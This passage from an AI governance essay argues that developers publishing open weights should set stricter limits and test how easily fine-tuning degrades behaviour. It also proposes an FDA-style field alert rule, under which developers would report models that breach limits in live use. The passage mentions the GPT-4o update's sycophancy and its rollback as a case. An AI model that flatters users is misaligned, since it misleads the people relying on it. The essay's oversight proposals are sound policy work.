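A developer cannot roll back a model whose weights people have downloaded. It can publish a better version and warn people about the old one, but it cannot delete their copies. Users can also fine-tune the weights, as Domingues and colleagues did, and end up with behaviour that the developer never tested. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore set stricter limits than it would for a hosted model. It should also fine-tune the candidate on a few harmless and harmful datasets to see how easily the model's behaviour gets worse.

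An easier rule to copy would be the one that requires drug makers to alert the FDA within three working days when a batch on sale fails its specification. A maker can skip this field alert report only if it shows within those three days that the test result was invalid. Otherwise it must report the failure even if it doesn't yet know the cause, then send a follow-up when its investigation ends.

An AI developer could adopt the same deadline for any released model that breaches a limit in live use. In the first report, the developer would name the behaviour, the limit and the affected version, give the measured rate and sample size, and say whether it had rolled the model back. In the follow-up, it would explain the cause and list any other models that might share that cause.

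The developer would also need to file a report whenever it rolls back a model, or makes an emergency change to its system prompt, because of the model's conduct. A field alert depends on a written specification, and OpenAI had no limit for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so a rule copied exactly from the drug industry would not have required a report in that case.
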